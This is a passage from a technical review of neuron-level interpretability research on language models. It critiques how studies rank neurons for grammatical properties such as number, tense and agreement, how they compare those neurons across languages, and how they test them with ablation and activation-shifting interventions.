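But these lists use absolute weights, so a neuron can enter a label's list because its activation is evidence against that label. A neuron that fires only on comparatives could look shared because it also appears in the list for plain adjectives, where it helps to tell *tall* from *taller*. Checking the signs of the weights would help, since a neuron that responds to all adjectives should usually have positive weights for all three tags.

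Durrani and colleagues conclude that XLNet's neurons are exclusive to particular properties, while neurons in BERT and the two ELMo models serve several. They infer this because the models need similar numbers of neurons in total, but XLNet has far fewer for each label.

Suppose each of 44 part-of-speech tags has a list of 20 neurons, which makes 880 entries in total. If the lists contain only 400 different neurons, the average neuron appears in 2.2 lists. With 10 neurons per tag there are 440 entries, so if there are still 400 different neurons, the average neuron appears in only 1.1 lists.

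This works only if the lists for the separate labels together make up the 400 neurons. If the researchers cut off each list another way, such as at a fixed share of the weight, short lists would show that each label is concentrated in a few neurons, not that the labels use different neurons. Counting the neurons that any two labels share would be a more direct test, but Durrani and colleagues don't report those counts.

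The penalties are a smaller problem here than in some other comparisons because BERT and XLNet had the same penalty settings for part-of-speech and semantic tags. But the same penalty can still affect the two models differently if one has larger activations.

The L1 penalty can also make shared neurons look exclusive, because it tends to favour one of two nearly identical neurons. If it favours one for past-tense verbs and the other for present-tense verbs, the two lists will not overlap, although both neurons respond to both tenses. The weight-based counts are therefore weak evidence that XLNet uses separate neurons for different properties. A stronger test would check whether the activations of XLNet's top neurons for one tag also distinguish other tags.

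### Number in Spanish and French

A multilingual model processes every language with the same neurons, so researchers can compare rankings across languages. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the neurons in layer 7 of multilingual BERT by mean difference and compared the top 100 from each ranking. The top 100 for number in Spanish and the top 100 for number in French had 70 neurons in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

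How much the rankings overlap across languages depends heavily on the ranking method. On the same data, rankings from a linear probe overlapped less, and those from the Gaussian probe hardly overlapped at all. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that this inconsistency may be a weakness of the Gaussian method.

Greedy selection could explain a low overlap between languages, since it tends to skip near-copies of neurons it has already chosen. If 20 near-copies track grammatical number equally well in Spanish and French, the mean difference ranks all 20 highly in both languages, but the Gaussian method may select one copy for Spanish and a different one for French, giving an overlap of zero. A low overlap between greedy rankings is therefore poor evidence that two languages use different neurons. Because neurons can be near-copies, 70 shared neurons may also represent far fewer than 70 separate signals.

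It would also help to know how much the rankings vary within one language. If rankings from two halves of the Spanish data shared only 75 neurons, the 70 shared by French and Spanish would be close to the maximum, but if the halves shared 98, the French and Spanish rankings would differ substantially.

### Forty-three languages

The latent-variable probe also selects neurons greedily, but it finds more overlap between languages than the Gaussian probe. Stańczak and colleagues used it to choose the top 30 neurons for each property in multilingual BERT. The sets for number overlapped significantly among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. The sets for gender also overlapped significantly, as did those for case between Russian and Polish. One possible reason for the difference between the probes is that the latent-variable probe keeps the same weights for every set of neurons. A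 neuron that nearly duplicates one already chosen can still add to the weighted sum, so greedy selection is less likely to skip it.

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues extended the comparison to 43 languages and 14 properties. They studied the last layer of multilingual BERT and of two sizes of XLM-R. For each property and language, they trained a latent-variable probe and selected the 50 most informative neurons. They put all forms of a word, such as *sing* and *sang*, in the same data split so that the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

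They then counted the shared neurons for each pair of languages that have the property, and used random sets to estimate how often chance would produce an overlap at least as large. Number alone has 666 language pairs, so a 5% threshold would produce about 33 false positives if there were no real sharing. To prevent this, they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/666, the next with 0.05/665 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

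On average, about 10 of the top 50 neurons (20%) overlapped, three times the number expected by chance in the two smaller models. The table shows the share of language pairs with significant overlap for the eight properties with the most pairs.

| Property | Pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
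| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Person | 276 | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Aspect | 153 | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

A pair of languages without significant overlap may still share more neurons than chance predicts. With 768 neurons, a single test requires 7 shared neurons to reach the 5% level. If the correction covers one property at a time, a pair must share about 12 neurons for grammatical number but 8 for polarity, which has three pairs. An overlap of 10 neurons would then be significant for polarity but not for number, so these percentages are better for comparing models on the same property than for comparing properties.

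Languages in the same genus (a close family group, such as the Baltic languages) shared more neurons than languages in different genera. Overlap also rose with the amount of text in a language that a model was trained on, and it usually fell when a property had more values. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that a larger set of values is harder to align. The task may also differ between languages. A probe for case has to make different distinctions in Finnish, which has about 15 cases, than in Arabic, which has three.

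They also conclude that languages share fewer neurons in larger models, perhaps because a small model has to reuse them. But this depends on how we count, because when we pool all 14 properties, 42% of pairs overlap significantly in XLM-R large, compared with 30% in XLM-R base. Number and part of speech account for almost half of all pairs, and overlap rises for both. Part of this increase could come from the larger model's 1,024 dimensions, which lower the overlap expected by chance and so make a given overlap more significant.

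About three quarters of the languages are Indo-European, so the study is better evidence for sharing within that family than for grammatical categories common to all languages.

### Neurons that affect agreement

Rankings from probes show where information about grammatical number is available. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, instead ranked neurons by their effect on the verb form a model predicts. For a sentence beginning *The doctor near the cars*, they gave one neuron the activation it would have had after *The doctors near the cars* and measured how far the model's preference shifted from *observes* to *observe*.

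The study compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each sentence structure. Within English, different structures shared significantly more neurons than chance predicts. In XGLM, a multilingual model that generates text, different languages also shared significantly more neurons than chance predicts, but far fewer than structures within one language did. The overlap between languages was no higher for the same structure than for different ones. In multilingual BERT, most overlaps between languages were not significant.

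This seems to conflict with the strong overlap for number in multilingual BERT, but the studies measure different things. The neurons that best reveal whether a noun is plural need not be the ones that most affect its verb. Mueller and colleagues also searched all the layers. If several neurons carry the same signal in different layers, a small difference between languages could change which ones reach the top 30.

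### One set of units for several kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven newer models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, Llama 3.2, Falcon 3, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Mistral. For English, they used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one. They located the neurons for each phenomenon in four steps:

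1. Run both sentences of every pair through the model.
2. Record every layer-output dimension at the last token and take its absolute value.
3. For each dimension, compare the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a Welch $t$-test.
4. Keep the 1% of dimensions with the highest $t$.

The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where $\mu$, $s^2$ and $n$ are the average, variance and number of sentences in each group. Dividing by the spread removes the advantage that highly variable neurons have in a plain mean difference. Taking absolute values has a cost, though. A dimension that averages 2 on grammatical sentences and −2 on ungrammatical ones separates them well, but the method can miss it because the magnitudes are the same.

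The selection of neurons was stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and repeated the procedure on each half, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their neurons, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

They then compared phenomena. BLiMP tests three kinds of agreement: between determiner and noun (*these cats*), between subject and verb (*the cats sleep*), and between a pronoun and the word it refers to (*the girl hurt herself*), called anaphor agreement. The table gives the average overlaps. The comparisons between languages come from Gemma alone.

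| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two tests of determiner–noun agreement | 68.91% |
| Two tests of subject–verb agreement | 40.29% |
| Two tests of anaphor agreement | 23.10% |
| Different kinds of agreement | 15.26–23.17% |
| Agreement and sentences with an odd word | 13.33% |
| Agreement in English and Russian | 9.99% |
| Agreement and other grammatical phenomena | 5.72–8.23% |
| Agreement in English and Chinese | 2.22% |
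| Random sets | 1% |

Different kinds of agreement share two to three times as many neurons with each other as with other phenomena. Phenomena within most other BLiMP categories share fewer neurons with each other. For example, different tests of quantifiers share few neurons, although each test selects its own neurons reliably. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models, while much other grammatical knowledge relies on separate neurons for each phenomenon.

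The comparison with odd words weakens this conclusion. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence strange but still grammatical. The neurons selected for agreement overlapped more with the neurons for these sentences (13.33%) than with those for other kinds of grammar, so some of the neurons common to all kinds of agreement may respond to any unexpected word. The researchers emphasise that 13.33% is below the overlap between kinds of agreement, but the lowest of those figures is only two percentage points higher.

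They also tested whether the neurons affect the models' behaviour. They set the top 1% for each phenomenon to zero and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for a random 1% of neurons. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma.

The effect looks less specific in two variations of the test. Setting the neurons to an average activation instead of zero reduced accuracy by 7.88 points for the selected neurons and 5.82 for random ones. Setting 5% of neurons to zero reduced it by 15.17 points for the selected neurons and 12.72 for random ones.

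None of these tests isolates the shared neurons. A researcher could test whether two kinds of agreement depend on the same neurons by removing only those common to both and checking whether accuracy falls on both.

In Gemma, tests of agreement in Russian and in Chinese also tended to share neurons within each language, though not in every category. The low overlap between English and Chinese is hard to interpret because the tests cover different phenomena. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, and the Chinese tests cover pronouns and classifiers (words that link a number to a noun and depend partly on the noun's meaning).

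A final experiment compared the neurons associated with subject–verb number agreement in Gemma across 90 languages. The overlap ranged from zero (for Tamil and Breton, for example) to 71.84% (for Serbo-Croatian and Czech). Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, overlap tended to rise with syntactic similarity.

### What could cause the overlap

The overlap may arise because a few high-variance dimensions rank near the top for every property. This is a serious concern for XLM-R, where Antverg and Belinkov found that every pair of mean-difference rankings overlapped at least as much as chance predicts, even for different properties. They suggest that some neurons encode several properties, but large activations could produce the same overlap. The significance test in *Same Neurons, Different Languages* doesn't rule out this explanation, because it treats all neurons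 as equally likely to be chosen.

High-variance dimensions do not explain the agreement results well. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their procedure on grammatical sentences with random labels, the overlap fell to 1.03%, which is chance level. No neuron was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, although one in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52. Mueller and colleagues found almost no overlap between agreement neurons and those for common word pairs such as *coaxial cable*.

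Shared vocabulary or spelling is harder to rule out. Spanish and French both form most plurals with *-s*, so a neuron that detects a final *-s* could rank highly for number in both. Keeping the forms of a word in one data split prevents memorisation within a language, but it doesn't remove endings or word pieces that two languages share. Syntactically similar languages, such as Serbo-Croatian and Czech, are also often related and share many words. The experiment with 57 languages doesn't separate these influences.

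Studies of neurons that respond mainly to particular languages give mixed evidence on whether similar languages share neurons. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) finds overlap between Chinese and Japanese, which share characters, and between close relatives such as Indonesian and Malay. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work on BLOOM in which similar languages did not necessarily share many neurons. Such neurons may identify a language without encoding its grammar, so both results are only indirect evidence.

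Neurons for number overlap among English, Russian and Arabic, which use three different scripts. This is the best evidence that spelling is not the only cause of overlap. But the overlap for number could reflect meaning as well as grammar, since plural nouns usually refer to several things in any language. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that languages do share neurons for meaning, with any two languages sharing about a sixth of the 500 neurons most selective for a concept. Grammatical gender would be a better test, because for most nouns it has little to do with meaning.

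Hindi and Urdu would make a useful comparison because they have nearly the same grammar but different scripts. If they share many more neurons for gender than language pairs with the same script but less similar grammar, spelling is unlikely to be the main reason for the overlap. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* already includes both languages in its data.

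## Whether the model uses the neurons that rank highest

A neuron that ranks highly for past tense has activations that vary with tense, but the model may not use it for tense. If the model does use it, changing those activations should change the output in a predictable way, for example by turning *sleeps* into *slept*. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they change chosen activations while the model runs and compare the new output with the original.

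### Information that later layers ignore

Each transformer layer adds to the vector it receives, so information about a word's form can stay in the vector even if no later step depends on it. Suppose $t$ is 1 for past-tense verbs and −1 for present-tense verbs, and $u$ is unrelated to tense. One neuron's activation is $u + t$ and another's is $u - t$. A probe that subtracts the second from the first gets $2t$ and identifies tense perfectly. If the next layer uses only their sum, $2u$, the tense cancels out. Both neurons can rank highly for tense, although the model's predictions can't depend on the tense information they carry.

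In this example, two common interventions give different results. Setting both neurons to zero removes $u$, so the model may start making errors, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it uses these neurons for tense. Changing $t$ from 1 to −1 lowers one neuron by 2 and raises the other by 2, so their sum and the prediction stay the same.

### Zeroing neurons during translation

Dalvi and colleagues ran an early test on their translation models. They compared LCA with a method that needs no tags, cross-model correlation. For this method, they trained several models with the same settings but different training sentences and different random starting weights. They scored each neuron $n$ by its highest correlation with any neuron $m$ in the other models:

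$$\text{score}(n) = \max_m \rho(n, m).$$

The reasoning is that if separately trained models develop similar neurons, those neurons are probably important for translation.

They then set neurons to zero while the model translated, and measured how much BLEU fell. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100. Removing the top 50 neurons by cross-model correlation lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Removing neurons in the order LCA ranked them for part of speech or semantics lowered BLEU less than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom.

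The neurons that best predict part of speech are therefore not the ones that matter most for translation. They matter more than the least important neurons, but without a comparison with random neurons, we can't tell whether they matter more than average.

A loss in BLEU also doesn't show what the removed neurons did. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) found that many neurons that rank highly by cross-model correlation track a word's position in the sentence. In one English–Spanish model, position explained 92% of the variance of the top neuron and 88% of the next. Removing such neurons could disrupt a translation without directly affecting any grammatical category.

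Some neurons that models share track grammar. Bau and colleagues took a tense neuron from an English–Arabic model and looked for its closest match in other models. The correlations reached 0.69 in absolute value for models that translate into French, but only 0.33 for models trained to copy English sentences. A model can copy *held* without separating its tense from the rest of the word. The difference therefore suggests that tense neurons develop partly because translation requires them.

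### Changing the tense, number or gender of a translation

Bau and colleagues also tried to control translations by changing individual neurons. They worked in four steps:

1. Tag the English sentences and their translations for a property, and match each English word to its translation.
2. Find the neurons in the English encoder that best predict the property of the translated word.
3. Set the top neurons to a new value on each English word that has the original label.
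4. Translate the sentence and check whether the matching word has the desired label.

The new value is

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average activation for the original label and $\mu_2$ is its average for the desired one. Setting $\beta$ to −1 gives the neuron the desired label's average, and larger negative values overshoot it.

Tense was the easiest property to control. The table shows what happened in English–Spanish translation when they changed a single neuron.

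| Change | Desired tense | Original tense | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 820 (67%) | 85 (7%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) |
| Present to past | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) |

The neuron clearly affects tense, since few words kept their original tense. Bau and colleagues count the words in the last column as a partial success because the tense disappeared. But some of these translations may have lost the verb, which would be a side effect. At the best settings for tense, the changes lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points.

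Number and gender were harder to control. With five neurons, the best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, and changing more neurons didn't help. Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are more distributed than tense. The rate for gender may also be low because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model often has to choose a different noun. In one example, the translation of *the interested parties* changed from *las partes* to *los partidos*, which usually means political parties.

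Larger changes also produced stranger translations. As Bau and colleagues raised the activation of a number neuron, the translation of *the interested parties* changed from plural to a correct singular, *la parte interesada*, and then to *gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but makes no sense. To change tense in Chinese, which doesn't usually mark it, they set a neuron to −50. A unit in this kind of recurrent network ordinarily outputs a value between −1 and 1, so no real sentence would produce −50. The Chinese result shows that the neuron can affect how the model expresses time, but it is weak evidence that the neuron normally does.

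### Zeroing and shifting in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov directly tested the difference between the information that neurons encode and the information that the model uses. They argue that earlier studies confused good probes with good rankings, and judged rankings by the information in the top neurons without checking whether the model uses it.

The researchers changed the top neurons from their three rankings (a linear probe, a Gaussian probe and mean differences) in layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. The later layers then processed the changed vectors and predicted a word at each position. The researchers didn't hide any words, so the model's normal task here is to reproduce each word it receives.

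They compared two interventions. *Ablation* sets the chosen neurons to zero. What they call *translation*, in the geometric sense, shifts the neurons towards another label:

$$h'_n = h_n + \alpha_n\,\big(q_n(z') - q_n(z)\big),$$

where $h_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, $q_n(z)$ is its average for the current label and $q_n(z')$ is its average for the new one. The coefficient $\alpha_n$ falls from $\beta$ for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one.

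Antverg and Belinkov measured the error rate, which is the share of outputs that differ from the original word. They also measured the share of outputs that have the correct lemma (dictionary form) but a different value for the property. If they shift tense and *makes* becomes *made*, the output counts towards both shares, whereas *make* or *prepared* counts only as an error.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons ranked highest by mean difference gave an error rate of 49%. In 37% of outputs, the lemma stayed the same but the gender changed, so about three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Zeroing the same neurons gave an error rate of 1%, with the intended kind of error in 0% of outputs.

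In most other cases too, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the output. The errors that did appear were mostly common words such as *and*, or mostly punctuation when 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed. In some cases, zeroing the *lowest*-ranked neurons produced more of the intended changes than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

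One reason may be that zeroing a gender neuron provides no evidence for the other gender. The remaining neurons still identify the original word, so the model can reproduce it. A shift moves many neurons towards the other gender at once, which can outweigh the evidence that remains.

The table compares the rankings for English tense and Spanish number. Each cell gives the share of outputs that changed as intended, then the number of shifted neurons beyond which that share rose little.

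| Property | Layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39%, 60 | 26%, 150 | 38%, 30 |
| English tense | 7 | 37%, 50 | 34%, 70 | 34%, 30 |
| English tense | 12 | 51%, 60 | 41%, 120 | 46%, 30 |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28%, 110 | 19%, 100 | 35%, 60 |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26%, 50 | 20%, 40 | 25%, 30 |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23%, 150 | 16%, 140 | 40%, 80 |

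The mean-difference ranking needs the fewest neurons in every row, but the linear probe's ranking has a slightly higher share for English tense in all three layers and for Spanish number in layer 7. Across the 24 combinations of language, property and layer in multilingual BERT, the mean-difference ranking has the highest share in 19 and the linear probe's ranking in 5. The two are much closer in XLM-R, where the mean-difference ranking leads in 11 combinations, the linear probe's ranking leads in 8, and they tie in 5.

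These results nearly reverse the probing results, where the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets and the mean difference usually came last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that a neuron can predict a property well even if the model doesn't use it for that property. But the Gaussian method tends to skip near-copies of neurons it has already selected. If the researcher shifts only the selected neurons, the near-copies still encode the original label, which may partly explain the method's low scores.

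The test is also narrow in scope because the model receives the word itself. The results show which neurons affect how the model reproduces a word's form, but not which ones it would use to work out the form of a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

### Does the shift favour the mean-difference ranking?

The intervention shifts each neuron's activation in proportion to the difference between its averages for two labels, and the mean-difference ranking sorts neurons by the size of that difference. For a property with two labels, the neurons this ranking places highest therefore shift at least as much in total as any other set of the same size. Larger shifts are more likely to change the output, so the test may favour this ranking even if its neurons are no more important to the model than those from other rankings.

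Suppose the top 50 neurons by mean difference have an average difference of 0.4 between labels, and the linear probe's top 50 have an average difference of 0.2. With equal coefficients, the intervention moves the neurons chosen by mean difference twice as far. If the next layer gives all 100 neurons weights of the same size, moving the neurons chosen by mean difference will have about twice the effect.

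Two of the findings fit this explanation. The mean-difference ranking produced more of the intended changes, but also more errors of other kinds. Antverg and Belinkov take this to mean that its neurons are also used for other properties, but larger shifts could also cause these errors. They also saw no clear difference between the rankings when they set neurons to zero, an intervention that doesn't use the difference between averages.

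The size of the shift can't explain everything, though, because the mean-difference ranking doesn't always do best. For English tense in layer 7 of XLM-R, it reached only 9% with 60 neurons, while the linear probe's ranking reached 34% with 50. A large difference in activation may also be a real reason for a neuron to have more influence, since later layers receive unnormalized activations.

A fairer test would adjust $\beta$ for each ranking so that every set of neurons moves the same total distance, or replace the chosen activations with those from a real sentence that has the other label. Either change would also help keep activations closer to normal values. Antverg and Belinkov set $\beta$ to 8, so a neuron at the top of the ranking moves by up to eight times the difference between its averages for the two labels. If it averages 1 on past-tense verbs and 0 on present-tense verbs, the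 shift takes it from 1 to about −7. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced fewer of the intended changes, so the reported shares measure what these neurons can do when pushed far outside their usual range.

### Starting from what the model does

Some researchers start with a task that requires grammar and look for the neurons that affect the model's performance on it, instead of ranking neurons with tags and then testing them. The usual task is subject–verb agreement. In *The boy near the cars greets the guy*, the model should prefer *greets* to *greet*, even though *cars* is plural and closer to the verb.

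In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network with 1,300 units. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still preferred the correct verb. Only two units, when zeroed, reduced accuracy on the hardest sentences to roughly chance level. Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones.

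| Start of sentence | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100% | Small or no drop | Small or no drop |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | Small or no drop | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | Small or no drop |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | Small or no drop |

A linear classifier trained on all units except 776 and 988 could still identify the subject's number for several words after the subject. But when a second noun with a different number appeared, the classifier became consistently wrong, because those units had switched to the new noun's number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units, and removing them reduced accuracy on easy sentences, where the subject is close to the verb. A probe applied only at the subject noun could rank both kinds of unit highly, although only units 776 and 988 reliably carry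 the subject's number past another noun.

Lakretz and colleagues also found that a probe's weights did identify some units that the network uses. They trained a ridge regression to predict how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence, and selected the units with unusually large weights. On sentences with a noun between subject and verb, removing these units together lowered accuracy more than removing random sets of the same size. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb. Its exceptionally strong connections to the two number units make them keep their current values instead of updating with new input. This is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy alone, because the connections explain how the unit affects agreement.

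Mueller and colleagues avoided zeroing in their study of transformers by giving each neuron its activation from a sentence whose subject has the other number. They measured the effect with the ratio

$$y = \frac{P(\textit{observe} \mid \textit{The doctor near the cars})}{P(\textit{observes} \mid \textit{The doctor near the cars})}$$

before and after the change. The neuron's effect is the average of $y_{\text{after}}/y_{\text{before}} - 1$. If the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the effect is 2. A negative effect means that the neuron favours the wrong verb form.

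They then swapped groups of the neurons that had the largest effects. For English sentences with nothing between subject and verb, the effect was largest when they swapped 8.7% of the neurons in multilingual BERT, or about 870 layer-output dimensions, and 16.5% in XGLM. When a relative clause came between subject and verb, the effect in XGLM kept growing with almost every group they added. Agreement over a distance therefore seems to involve most of XGLM, whereas two units were critical in the recurrent network.

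In multilingual BERT, swapping the best set of neurons had an effect of about 340 on simple agreement, but swapping all the neurons had an effect close to zero. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to a large number of neurons that weakly favour the wrong form and cancel out the others. They infer that tests of the model's output underestimate how sensitive its neurons are to agreement. However, the larger effect comes from mixing activations from the singular version of a sentence with activations from the plural version, a combination that never occurs in ordinary text.

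### Grammatical neurons in newer models

Most ways of scoring single neurons favor high activations. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) show in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* that low values can matter too. They studied MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. The nonlinearity in these models maps negative inputs to outputs between about −0.28 and 0, which preserves some of the differences between those inputs.

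Kong and colleagues selected neurons by the distribution of their inputs rather than by linguistic tags. They chose the 1% in each layer whose inputs to the nonlinearity were furthest from a normal distribution, about 4,600 neurons across all layers of Llama. They then set only the negative inputs of these neurons to zero. As controls, they did the same to a random 1% and to a much larger set of neurons with nearly normal distributions, sized to damage the prediction of ordinary text about as much as the selected 1% did.

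The table shows how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair. TSE tests agreement and similar dependencies, while BLiMP covers a wider range of grammar.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 81.5% |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
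| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3, TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3, BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 82.4% | 81.3% |

On eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, the pattern in Llama reversed, with errors rising by about 4 points on average for the selected neurons and about 11 for the matched control. The selected neurons therefore matter particularly for grammar in Llama and Mistral. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3, where the drops were smaller and errors rose more for the selected neurons than for the control on four of the eight reasoning and knowledge tests.

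Some of these neurons also separate grammatical categories. In Pythia, one takes clearly different negative values on *for* and *the*, and another separates past-tense verbs from other words. Intersection over union with a threshold above zero would miss a distinction between two negative values. Kong and colleagues found that the intervention did more damage in Llama layers with more such distinctions. They caution that this may partly result from the intervention's design, because zeroing negative values erases those distinctions.

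*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller effect from zeroing whole neurons identified as syntactic. Accuracy on BLiMP fell by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues find much smaller groups of neurons for narrower tasks. They ran ten million texts through Llama 3.1 8B, estimated which MLP neurons most affected each prediction, and grouped neurons that were often important together. They then tested each group on new texts in two ways. A group is *necessary* if setting it to zero substantially changes the prediction. It is *sufficient* within its layers if the prediction survives when they zero nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers.

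One group of six neurons, in six different layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after *an*. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 texts ending in *an*, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. For example, the most likely word after *Diagnostic services play an* changed from *essential* to *crucial*. They then kept these six and four others that are among the most important neurons in their layers for more than 20% of texts, and removed the remaining neurons in those layers, about 86,000. The median divergence was 0.053. The rest of the model still worked normally, so the six neurons are sufficient only for what the MLP blocks in those layers contribute.

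A group of nine neurons determines whether the model writes *is* or *are* after *there*, and another nine detect the plural *-s*. Without the plural group, the model continues *some NGOs* as if the last word were singular. Checking whether the plural neurons rank at the top for plural nouns by LCA or mean difference would test these rankings against neurons that the model is known to use.

Such groups account for only part of what the model does. A group met the tests for at least one layer in 10.3% of new texts. The model's predictions on the other texts may depend on many more neurons, or on groups that the search missed.

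Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, intervened on the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. When they removed plural features from a plural subject in Pythia-70M, the model produced singular verbs. Changing singular features worked less well, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Only some of the features they found on plural nouns affect the verb, so even for one property of one word, the model encodes more than it uses for agreement.

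### What an intervention can and cannot establish

If changing a set of neurons turns *sleeps* into *slept* and alters little else, those neurons can affect tense in the output, at least in that layer and on those sentences. A probe cannot show this. It is harder to establish whether the model normally relies on those neurons.

Redundancy makes a negative result hard to interpret. Suppose three neurons signal that a noun is plural, and any two are enough for the correct verb. Removing one neuron never changes the verb, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the model uses none of them. Similarly, Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one of the six neurons for *an* does almost no damage, while removing several at once can disrupt the prediction. Testing groups of neurons helps, but there are too many possible groups to test them all.

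A positive result is difficult to interpret when the intervention gives neurons unnatural activations, because the model's response can reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Zero can be an unnatural value. If a neuron averages 5 on singular nouns and 6 on plural ones, zero is unlike either. Using the neuron's average activation or its value from another sentence avoids this, but can still produce combinations of activations that never occur together. Averages also reflect any other differences between two groups of words. If past-tense verbs appear mostly in news reports and present-tense verbs in instructions, shifting neurons from one average to the other changes the style as well as the tense.

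A drop in accuracy on a grammar test isn't enough to show that the removed neurons are specific to grammar, because removing neurons that help the model identify words in general also affects agreement. Removing a random set of the same size is a useful control, but it usually damages the model less overall, so the selected neurons can look more specialised than they are. Kong and colleagues used a matched control, which is better. Antverg and Belinkov checked each output directly, measuring whether it kept the same lemma with a changed label.

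## Whether individual neurons are the right units

Every neuron ranking takes the coordinates of a vector as its units. The same vector can be described by many sets of coordinates, just as a place on a map can be located by its distances north and east or by its distances along two diagonal streets, and neurons are one such set. There is a good reason to prefer this set for MLP neurons, but a much weaker one for layer-output dimensions, which most BERT-era rankings use.

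### Rotating the axes

Suppose one neuron's activation is $s$, which is 1 on plural nouns and −1 on singular ones. Another neuron's activation is $u$, which has nothing to do with number and follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first neuron identifies number perfectly. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates

$$r_1 = \frac{s-u}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{s+u}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

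A plural noun with $u = 3$ had activations of 1 and 3. Its new coordinates are −1.41 and 2.83, so someone who sees only $r_1$ would call it singular. Either new coordinate alone gives the right number for 84% of nouns. But $(r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt{2} = s$, so a linear probe on both coordinates still identifies number perfectly. The rotation loses no information and only changes how many "neurons" the property needs, from one to two. In a 768-dimensional vector, a rotation can spread a property over all 768 coordinates.

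We can rotate a transformer's layer outputs without changing its predictions if we multiply every matrix that writes to them by a rotation and every matrix that reads from them by the inverse rotation. Training therefore does little to favor putting plurality on one axis over spreading it across many. Layer normalization breaks this symmetry slightly, because it multiplies each dimension by its own learned scale.

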